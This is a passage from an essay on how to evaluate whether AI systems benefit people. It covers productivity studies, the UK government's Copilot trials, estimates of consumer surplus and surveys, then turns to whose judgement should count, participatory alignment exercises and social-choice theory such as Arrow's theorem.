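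Deming's point about timing seriously weakens the claim that AI caused the whole gap. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI caused the recent widening, because the gap has grown steadily since August 2025, while companies were using AI more. AI probably caused some of the gap, but these data cannot show how much. They also don't show what happened to the young people who would otherwise have had those jobs, and a year of unemployment does much more harm than a year in a different job that pays as well.

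### From activity to output and welfare

Programmers leave an unusually complete record of their work, so researchers can follow AI's effects from the first line of code to the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined one company with a "2x mandate" for its developers. As AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

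For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now has 310. Colleagues used to review 89 of the 100 and now review about 211 of the 310. They therefore review more than twice as many as before, but the number that get no human review has grown ninefold, from 11 to about 99. AI reviewers have partly taken over this work and now cover 84 per cent of pull requests, up from 19 per cent.

The company accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes. This would be reassuring if reviewers were as strict as before, but each had about twice as much work, so the study cannot establish that they were. It also did not include a similar company without the mandate, so it cannot show how much of the growth was due to AI.

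*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides a better comparison. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matches those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers saved up to 180 per cent more changes to their code. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, summarises what happened at later stages of development.

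| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Changes to code | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |
| App downloads and user reviews | No corresponding rise |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weight on each, is:

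output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Let A be the work that AI does and H the work that people do, with both starting at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work could not raise output by more than 26 per cent. The equal weights on A and H are only illustrative, but the example shows how a huge increase in coding can produce a modest increase in software.

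*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which used a different method, also found a large gap between the use of AI and its effect on output. It estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

The extra software may be useful even though downloads stayed flat. People have limited time for apps, so they may switch to better ones without downloading more, and many programs never reach an app store. But an evaluator who judged these tools by changes to code would report an effect six times as large as one who counted releases, and neither number measures whether people are better off. To measure that, an evaluator would need to ask users, for instance, how much they would pay to keep the software.

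## What users and the public report

Asking people is the cheapest way to find out whether AI benefits them, and some benefits, such as relief from a tedious task, are hard to detect any other way. Employers and developers ask users to rate a tool or estimate what they gained from it, which shows how satisfied users are and what effects they believe the tool had. Economists ask how much money users would want to give the tool up, to measure how strongly they want to keep it. Pollsters and interviewers ask people, including those who never use AI, about their hopes and fears for AI in general. A person can be satisfied with a chatbot and refuse $100 to give it up, yet still worry about AI's effect on her country.

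### Time saved in the British civil service

In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it.

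The 26 minutes comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered towards the end of the trial. Each chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

The people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2 per cent of them had never used it, but usage data suggest that about 20 per cent of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes (26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000).

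The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 users kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department then corrected for wasted and extra work. If someone spent half an hour generating a picture that she never used, or would never have made without Copilot, the department counted that time as lost.

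| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The correction explains part of the difference between the two evaluations. Users in the cross-government survey reported saving 19 minutes on presentations and 9 minutes on scheduling, and nobody deducted the extra work from those savings.

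The Department for Business and Trade also looked at whether the time savings had improved productivity. It found no robust evidence that they had, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. This does not show that Copilot had no effect. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data on it, and it interviewed only six colleagues without licences. Those colleagues could easily have missed a real effect, because someone who finishes a 450-minute day's work in 424 minutes and uses the other 26 equally well gets only about 6 per cent more done.

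Time saved can also benefit someone without raising output. Some users spent it on more strategic work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime. The walk benefits the employee, but productivity figures don't include that benefit, and the taxpayers who fund the licence may not count it as one.

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results. People with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. They took longer to analyse data in Excel (25 minutes against about 21) and were less accurate (1.5 out of 5 against 2.7), although the diaries had shown that Copilot saved time on data analysis. Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of these gaps.

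### How the Treasury would test it

HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, a supplement to the British government's evaluation handbook, the Magenta Book, advises departments to consider a randomised trial first. Software licences are easy to switch on and off, so a department can randomly choose who gets an AI tool, who gets it first, or who is encouraged to use it. The Treasury also tells evaluators to record conditions beforehand, describe exactly what the comparison group has, and check whether effects differ between groups of people.

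In the Treasury's invented example, civil servants who write briefing notes for ministers are chosen at random to get an AI tool. Those with the tool take 3 hours 15 minutes per note, and the others take 4 hours 55. An expert who doesn't know who used AI gives the two sets of notes almost the same marks, 80 and 81 per cent. This is much better evidence than users' estimates, because the time saved is measured against a comparison group and someone other than the user judges quality. But both groups write about five notes. Those with AI save more than eight hours in total (5 × 100 minutes) but don't write more notes, so the ministers benefit only if the civil servants do something useful with that time.

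The guidance was published too late to shape the Copilot trials. GovDiff's *The Magenta Book* (2026), a log of changes to the government's web page, lists the guidance's publication date as 17 December 2024, two weeks before the cross-government trial ended.

The Department for Business and Trade nearly ran a randomised trial of Copilot. It gave about 70 per cent of its licences to volunteers and the rest to about 300 randomly chosen staff. If it had measured the work of the randomly chosen staff and of similar staff who were not chosen, it could have estimated Copilot's effect without relying on anyone's guess. But it collected diaries only from licence holders, and just 18 per cent of the diaries came from people chosen at random.

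The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers about work from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. This meant users didn't have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot. After adjusting for differences in jobs, demographics and attitudes to AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks and raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a 7-point scale.

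The 19 minutes appears to be an average over the eight tasks, because the two largest savings, 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on emails, add up to more than 19. It is therefore not simply a more careful version of the earlier 26-minute estimate. Staff reported all the times themselves, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Managers and colleagues had nominated many of the people who received licences, and others had volunteered, so these people may have worked faster than their colleagues anyway.

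### The price of giving AI up

Many people use chatbots for free, so the makers' revenue is a poor measure of what users gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Researchers can estimate it by asking people who already have the product how much money they would accept to go without it.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published an early estimate for generative AI in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a blog post, quotes their figures. The average American user would want $98 to give up these tools for a month, and 82 million adults used them regularly:

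$98 × 82 million users × 12 months ≈ $96 billion a year

Collis and Brynjolfsson give $97 billion, presumably because they used unrounded figures. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison of that figure with the roughly $7 billion that four leading companies earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, updated the estimate with a survey of 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw only one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

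share who accept p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)

average value = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (1 − share who accept p) dp

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and α and β are the values that best fit the answers. The integral adds up the share of people who would refuse each amount. If 30 per cent would refuse $100, for example, the hundredth dollar adds 30 cents to the average.

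The average value per user was $124.50 a month. With about 115.3 million users, the annual surplus was $172 billion ($124.50 × 115.3 million × 12). The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The total rose after March because the number of users grew, even though the average value per user fell slightly.

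The average of $124.50 is a poor guide to the typical user. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent of those offered $500 refused it. Even if those who refused valued AI at exactly $500 each, they would account for $60 of the average (0.12 × $500). Without the $500 cap, the total would be larger but would depend even more on a small group of people.

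The offers were hypothetical, and people often answer differently when an offer is real. Someone who needs AI for work may also refuse $500 to give it up because stopping would get her into trouble with her boss, in which case part of the value belongs to her employer. The increase in reported value between surveys is more reliable than the amount reported in any one survey, because these problems probably affected each survey similarly.

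Richer people may also ask for more money even if a chatbot helps them no more than it helps others, but this seems to matter little here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and the sum people asked for, and it was not statistically significant once they controlled for how people used AI.

Habit and dependence are a more serious problem. How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of the payment they wanted, which could be because the tool is useful or because it is hard to give up. The question also measures what someone would lose by stopping tomorrow, but to judge whether AI has made her life better, an evaluator needs to know how her life would have gone if she had never started.

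Ruth, the widow with the chatbot, illustrates how people can want a large payment to give up a product that has left them worse off. By her own ratings, her weeks scored 58 before the chatbot and 56 with it, once the novelty had worn off. Suppose the choir has given away her place and her sister no longer rings, so without the chatbot she would watch television every evening, for a score of 42 (7 × 2 × 3). Losing the chatbot would lower her weekly score by 14 points, so she would want a substantial payment to give it up, even though her score is 2 points lower than if she had never subscribed. People will want more in return for giving up a product the more it crowds out its alternatives.

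Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2020 that Facebook users typically wanted about $100 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. But when the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to do it, those people ended up slightly happier than the others. Chatbots may be different, but researchers could test them in the same way.

The method also misses harm to other people. Suppose every student in a class uses AI to polish essays and the teacher grades on a curve. Each student would want a large payment to be the only one to stop, because her grade would fall, but the whole class might prefer that everyone stopped. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern with TikTok. American students wanted an average of $59 to leave it for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave.

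The $183 billion figure leaves out people who have never used AI, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues ended the survey for them. An illustrator who lost her clients to AI and has always refused to use it is therefore not counted. The researchers acknowledge that the figure also omits side effects such as addiction and loss of expertise. They add that it may be too low, because a year without AI may be worse for people than twelve separate months without it, and because people may forget about AI inside other products, such as search engines. The figure is good evidence that some Americans badly want to keep these tools, but it does not estimate AI's net benefit to the country.

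### Surveys and interviews

Opinion polls can include people who don't use AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Pew survey of 25 countries that spring, the median shares were 34 per cent more concerned, 16 per cent more excited and 42 per cent equally concerned and excited. In South Korea only 16 per cent were more concerned than excited.

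These answers describe how people feel about a trend. Someone who worries about AI may still benefit from the chatbot she uses, just as a driver can be glad of her car and still worry about traffic.

Pew asked more directly about benefit in 2024, when it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Answer | AI experts (%) | Public (%) |
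|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| The growing use of AI is more likely to benefit than to harm me personally | 76 | 24 |

On the second question, both groups could be right. AI experts have skills that employers pay highly for, so many will gain even if most people don't. On the first question, the groups disagree, because both are predicting what will happen to the same country. The experts know more about what AI can do, but its effect on the country also depends on wages, schools and laws, which most of them don't study. Many of them also earn their living from AI. Members of the public know more about their own jobs. The survey measures expectations for the next 20 years and doesn't show which group's are more accurate.

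Interviews let people explain their answers. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of about 81,000 interviews in which a version of its chatbot, Claude, asked Claude users what they wanted from AI and what they feared. When it asked whether AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, 81 per cent said yes.

A step towards a goal can be small, and a person can take one while losing something else that matters more. The sample also leaves out people who never tried Claude or who stopped using it. With 81,000 interviews, the error due to chance is only about a third of a percentage point, but interviewing more users would not correct for the missing people. Some users may also be more polite about AI when an AI system interviews them.

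Anthropic sells Claude, and it chose the questions, the interviewer and the method of analysis, so there is good reason for another organisation to repeat the study with people who use other chatbots or none. The answers are still worth considering, and Anthropic did report people's fears as well as their hopes. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were also more likely to worry about becoming dependent on it, which a satisfaction score would not have shown.

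### Can people be wrong about being benefited?

If a user says that AI has made her life better, an evaluator needs a good reason to disagree. People's statements about their own minds have a special standing that philosophers call first-person authority. John Stuart Mill applied a similar idea to people's interests in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. On the preference account of a good life, an outsider also can't dismiss what the user wants as a mistake about the facts.

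One user in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot illustrates Mill's point. The user, who has a hearing disability, had found meetings exhausting because a moment's inattention meant missing something. With Copilot taking notes, the user could relax enough to take a sip of water. Measuring time would not have detected that benefit, and an evaluator who never asked users would not have known to look for it.

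The case against relying on such reports is that "AI has benefited me" is partly a claim about cause and effect. To know it is true, a person has to know how things would have gone without AI, which she can't observe any better than an outsider can. The experiments in earlier sections show how badly people can misjudge this. The developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, many of the Turkish pupils didn't notice they had learned less, and people rated flattering advice more highly even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

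People can also be wrong about their feelings. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people often fail to notice moods they have grown used to, much as they stop hearing the hum of a refrigerator. A worker who has been slightly anxious since her office adopted AI might sincerely report that she feels fine. This argument is harder to apply to a particular person, because the evaluator needs other evidence of her mood, such as how well she sleeps or what her family has noticed.

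People have the best evidence about what they enjoy and care about, so an evaluator should generally believe a user who says that her work has become less tiring. Users' estimates of how many minutes they saved, or what they would have learned without AI, deserve no special weight, and a good measurement should override them. If a questionnaire's only question is "Has AI helped you?", the answers mix both kinds of claim, and the evaluator can't tell which part of an answer to trust.

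Proving that a user was mistaken about an AI's effects doesn't settle whether he benefited. A developer who learns that AI slowed him down by a fifth may stop using it, or he may decide that more pleasant work is worth the lost time. The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner offers a test for such cases in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that a person's satisfaction with her life is authoritative if it is informed and her own, meaning that it would survive learning the relevant facts and does not result from manipulation or social pressure.

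An evaluator could apply the first half of the test to Ruth by showing her how her evenings have changed since she subscribed. If she then wished she had stayed in the choir, her earlier satisfaction would be poor evidence that the chatbot was good for her. If she was still content, the evaluator would have to find out whether the chatbot had shaped that contentment, and Ruth may not be able to tell.

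## Whose judgement should count

Ruth may be the best judge of whether she enjoys her evenings with the chatbot. But her sister now gets fewer phone calls and the choir has lost a singer, and nobody consulted either of them. A verdict on the chatbot has to include their losses, and someone has to decide how much they matter.

An evaluator counts people by including the effects on them in the verdict. People have a say if they help set the criterion and the weights. The school that tested a maths tutor counted every pupil, because it marked everyone's exam. But the pupils had no say, because the head teacher alone decided to judge the tutor by exam marks rather than by how many pupils wanted to continue with maths.

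An evaluator can count people's interests without giving them a say in the judgement, and people can have a say when their own interests aren't at stake. A baby's interests can count even though the baby can't vote, and a doctor on an ethics committee can help judge a system that will never affect her. Adults who can speak for themselves usually need both. If the evaluator counts their interests without asking them, she may misjudge what they care about. If she only gives a person one vote in ten, the other nine voters can ignore a loss that falls on that person alone.

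### Who is affected

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, sorts the people around a system into five rings in its draft guide, *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*. The developers are in the middle, surrounded by the rest of the organisation, then customers and regulators, then consumers who feel the effects directly, and finally society at large. People in the outer rings have little influence on the design, even when it affects them greatly. The guide sensibly tells companies to treat any list of stakeholders they draw up internally as incomplete.

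Many of the people and animals that a system affects never use it.

| Who | A possible effect | Who could speak for them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | A firm hires fewer juniors because AI does their work | Unions, though the people whom the firm never hired may have no union |
| Pupils' families | A tutor ends the nightly argument about homework | The families |
| People in other countries | Fraudsters use a chatbot to write to them in their own language | Their governments, if the developer listens |
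| Future people | AI speeds up research on clean energy, or uses a lot of dirty energy | A public official such as the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales |
| Animals | Cameras find a sick pig sooner, or let a farmer crowd more pigs into a shed | Vets and animal welfare scientists |

Judging whether a system benefits future people is difficult for a reason Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose an AI dating service introduces two people who would never have met, and they have a daughter. The usual comparison, between how well off someone is with the system and without it, doesn't work for her because she wouldn't exist without the service. An evaluator can instead compare how well off people will be in fifty years with the system and without it, even if they are different people in each case.

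Some philosophers would count AI systems too. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that things may already go well or badly for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents. On many theories of desire, a state that guides behaviour like this is a desire, and on the preference account of a good life, satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that most people would reject this conclusion, often because they think nothing can be good for a system that feels nothing. They reply that an agent can have well-being without conscious experience, which is the most disputable step in their argument. Counting agents would also be awkward in practice, because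 a developer can run a million copies of one, and even a tiny weight for each copy could add up to more than the interests of a town.

No evaluator can study everyone, but a developer can at least say whom a system is for. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) want assessments of each use of AI to name the intended beneficiaries and establish whether it would help society as a whole or only a small group. They also want the harm to people measured locally and globally. Their historical example is the Luddites, textile workers in Nottingham who lost their livelihoods to machines that benefited society in general.

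Naming the beneficiaries makes a claim of benefit easier to check. If the maths tutor's maker says it is for pupils who struggle, the school can look at the weakest quarter, whose marks fell by 6 points, and conclude that the tutor failed at its purpose even though the average rose. If the maker says only that it is for "humanity", the school doesn't know whose marks to check. A list of intended beneficiaries also leaves out the people who lose, so the maker should have to name them too.

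### Experts, the people affected and the public

The case for leaving the verdict to experts is that people often can't observe how an AI system affects them. The developers in METR's trial needed its results to find out that AI had slowed them down. The best objection is that people can know a system's effects without knowing how much those effects should matter. The two doctors with the infection alarm had the same evidence but disagreed about the alarm's value.

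Experts can report a system's effects and let others decide how much each one matters, as the Treasury's analysts do when they give ministers a switching value. This is a good division of labour, but patients also need a say before the study starts, when the experts are deciding what to measure. If nobody records how much false alarms frighten patients, nobody can give that fear any weight in the final judgement.

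The people affected have a strong claim because they live with the result, and they often know things that a designer doesn't. A parent may know that her son does his homework on a phone with a cracked screen. But the people affected may ignore costs to everyone else. Radiologists might reject a screening system that threatens their jobs even if it would find more cancers. It is also hard to say how much influence each person should have when some have far more at stake than others.

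In 2010 the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. The council's energy adviser left 800 households £60 better off each and 200 poorer households £100 worse off each. With one vote per household, the adviser wins by 800 to 200. With one vote per pound at stake, it wins by 48,000 to 20,000. If the council also applies the Treasury's weights for income, it loses by 48,000 to about 49,200. These last two results match the evaluator's totals without and with weights. If people vote for their own interests, voting by stakes is another way of adding up gains and losses, and someone still has to choose the weights.

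The general public has a claim to judge a system that affects nearly everyone a little or that taxpayers fund. But most people know little about any particular system and have no reason to study it. One response is a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen at random and given time and evidence. In 2016 the Irish government gave the question of abortion to 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners and recommended changing the constitution. In 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to change it. In 2024 Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI.

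An assembly can overlook small minorities. If a system harms 1 per cent of the population, a randomly selected assembly of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A better design would reserve some seats for the people most affected and set minimum protections that limit what the majority can impose on them.

### What changed when developers asked

One early attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who resembled the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

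The organisers wanted statements that different camps could accept, so they used a score that Polis calculates for each statement after sorting voters into opinion groups. In simplified form, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

Suppose two groups are the same size. One statement has the support of 98 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, and another has the support of 72 per cent of each. The second statement scores higher (0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52, against 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49), even though the first has more supporters overall (74 per cent against 72). By choosing this rule, the organisers gave each group some power to block the statements the other favoured.

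The resulting list of principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small research model on each list. The two models were about equally good at language and maths, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias in a test of stereotypes about nine kinds of social group. The exercise led to a modest change in a product when, in 2024, Anthropic added one of its principles, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the list used for Claude 3.

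OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise for the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained their choices. The requests covered subjects on which people's values differ, such as politics and sex. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time.

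That figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's even where the document was vague. OpenAI also wrote the requests and generated the answers, so participants could choose only from what may have been a narrow range. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models.

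Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news page from a company that sells access to chatbots, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had supported allowing erotica for adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI put off a decision on the erotica and declined to allow more tailored political content.

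OpenAI refused tailored political content because of the risk of mass manipulation, which nobody can see by looking at one conversation. This is a good reason, but OpenAI could have explained it to the participants and then asked them again. Instead, it treated their views as advice and made the final decision without checking any of the final proposals with them. OpenAI did publish the data and explain its refusals, so outsiders can at least compare what people asked for with what they got. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that OpenAI was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

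The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds in which more than 6,000 people in 70 countries answered questions and gave their reasons through an AI-run interface. Each round has about 1,000 participants, divided among regions by population. Prolific, the company that recruits them, accepts people from hard-to-reach regions first come, first served, which probably favours those who are often online. With 70 countries, a round averages about 14 people per country, too few to show what any one country thinks.

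The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page says that one purpose of the project is to inform specific decisions about AI. The project's index reports opinions, such as a wish for AI to be a tutor to children and not a friend, but it doesn't name a model that a developer changed as a result. Regular surveys may still influence developers gradually, in ways that are hard to trace. But until someone can identify a decision that the surveys changed, they are better evidence of what people think about AI than that people have a say in it.

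### How far people disagree about harm

Participation is harder when people disagree. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much people disagree about harm in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 possible chatbot requests from 0 (harmless, such as a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they took nearly two thirds of the requests from the middle of the range. People disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm. One request asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Because of this selection, the results don't show how much people disagree about ordinary requests.

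Participants who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But these and other personal traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27.3 per cent. Personal traits could never have explained most of the variation, because the requests differed so much. Even so, because these traits explained so little, a panel with the right numbers of men, women and graduates may still have an unusual mix of views. Choosing people at random helps more, because it tends to balance traits that nobody thought to list.

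Li and colleagues also tested whether AI could predict each person's ratings. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 26 points on average when it was given the group's average ratings of 100 other requests, and by about 20 when it was given the person's own ratings of those requests. Random guesses were off by about 39.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the group and its members. They scored new answers using criteria that OpenAI's participants had written and rated, and 982 people then ranked those answers. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about three quarters of comparisons, but matched individual people's choices in only a little over 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

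The criteria also conflicted. For a question about universal basic income, the full list included criteria for both a clear, one-sided stance and arguments on both sides. Hitzig and colleagues produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per question. For this question, the shorter list kept only the request for pros and cons. They acknowledge that the shorter lists tend to reflect the dominant views among participants.

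One response to disagreement is to give everyone a chatbot that follows their own standards. This works for matters that concern only the user, such as how much swearing she will put up with, but it fails when the chatbot's output affects other people. If one man's chatbot helps him write abusive messages, his victim receives them regardless of the settings on her own chatbot.

### Three groups and three tutors

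A school also has to make some choices for everyone. Suppose it has money for one AI tutor and must choose among three designs. Design A gives help whenever a pupil asks. Design B gives help only after the pupil has tried the problem. Design C sends a weekly report to parents. Pupils, teachers and parents vote as groups, with one vote per group.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
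| Pupils | A | B | C |
| Teachers | B | C | A |
| Parents | C | A | B |

Suppose a school is choosing between three designs for an AI system, A, B and C. Pupils and parents prefer A to B, pupils and teachers prefer B to C, and teachers and parents prefer C to A. Whichever design the school buys, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

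A cycle lets whoever runs the meeting choose the winner, because the design kept back until the second vote always wins. If the head teacher holds a vote between A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

She might hope to escape by using a better voting rule. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no way of turning people's rankings into a group ranking without cycles can meet all four of these conditions:

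- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting can produce cycles. A points system doesn't, but it breaks the third condition. Suppose three pupils and two teachers each give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. The pupils rank the designs A, B, C and the teachers rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points (3 × 1 + 2 × 2), and A gets 6 (3 × 2). If the teachers come to prefer A to C and rank the designs B, A, C, then A gets 8 points and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Teachers who expect this have a reason to pretend that they still prefer C to A.

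Arrow's theorem doesn't mean that every group choice is arbitrary. Cycles can't occur if the designs differ only in how much help they give, and each voter likes a design less the further it is from her ideal amount. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other design. Amartya Sen and others have pointed out that rankings leave out how strongly people feel.

| | A | B | C |
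|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Teachers | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Parents | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 27 | 15 |

The rankings are the same as before, but B now wins easily because pupils and parents like it almost as much as their first choices. Comparing scores works only if a pupil's 9 means the same as a parent's 9. People can also exaggerate their scores.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues argue that developers who train models on people's ratings are already combining conflicting judgements, often without noticing that they have chosen a rule for doing so. Since no rule is perfect, developers should decide which properties matter for their purpose and choose a rule that has them.

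It is useful for a voting rule to give the same result when near-copies of an option are added. Suppose 55 pupils want a tutor that gives hints and 45 want one that gives full solutions. If the supplier offers the hints tutor in two colours, the votes for it may split 28 to 27, and the solutions tutor wins with 45. Language models can easily produce dozens of nearly identical answers, so this property matters more for AI than for most elections.

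Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several systems for groups that disagree. The school could do that with designs A and B by letting each teacher choose a setting. It would be harder with design C, because the pupils who object to the weekly report live with the parents who want it.

### Consultation without power

A fair voting rule is of little use if the organisers have already settled the important questions. In *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019), Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, criticises computer scientists who work on projects for "social good" without saying what good means, as if everyone will recognise it. They have applied the label to police tools, for example, even though people disagree deeply about what the police should do. A tool that sends more officers to a district may look good to a shopkeeper there but bad to a teenager they keep stopping.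 Green adds that even a well-meant tool can entrench a bad system by making it run more smoothly.

A team can answer Green without waiting for everyone to agree on what "good" means. Green's argument therefore need not delay a project, including one with an aim that nearly everyone shares, such as finding cancers earlier. The team can write down its criterion before it begins and say who is likely to reject it. For the policing tool, it could report burglaries and stops of innocent people separately, so that the shopkeeper and the teenager can each see the number they care about.

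Consulting people doesn't guarantee them any influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", their term for involvement that makes a project look legitimate while leaving power where it was. They also point out that people already do a great deal of work for AI, such as labelling data, for little or no pay. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made a similar complaint about city planning in 1969, when she classed consultation as tokenism unless people had some assurance that officials would act on their views.

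Some consultations are open to this criticism even though the organisers are sincere. A company that picks the questions, the participants and the method of analysis, and then decides which results to adopt, can learn a lot from the public without giving up any control. The simplest check is to compare the plans from before and after the consultation. An unchanged plan may have been a good one already, so it also helps to ask the organisers what response from the public would have changed it, because if they can't name one, they were only asking for approval.

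Sloane and colleagues recommend paying participants, fitting the process to the setting and recording failed exercises so that others can learn from them. Organisers can go further by saying in advance which decisions are open and promising to explain any refusal in writing. They can also give participants a limited power. For example, the head teacher might announce that the school will not switch on the weekly reports if more than half of the pupils and parents vote against them.

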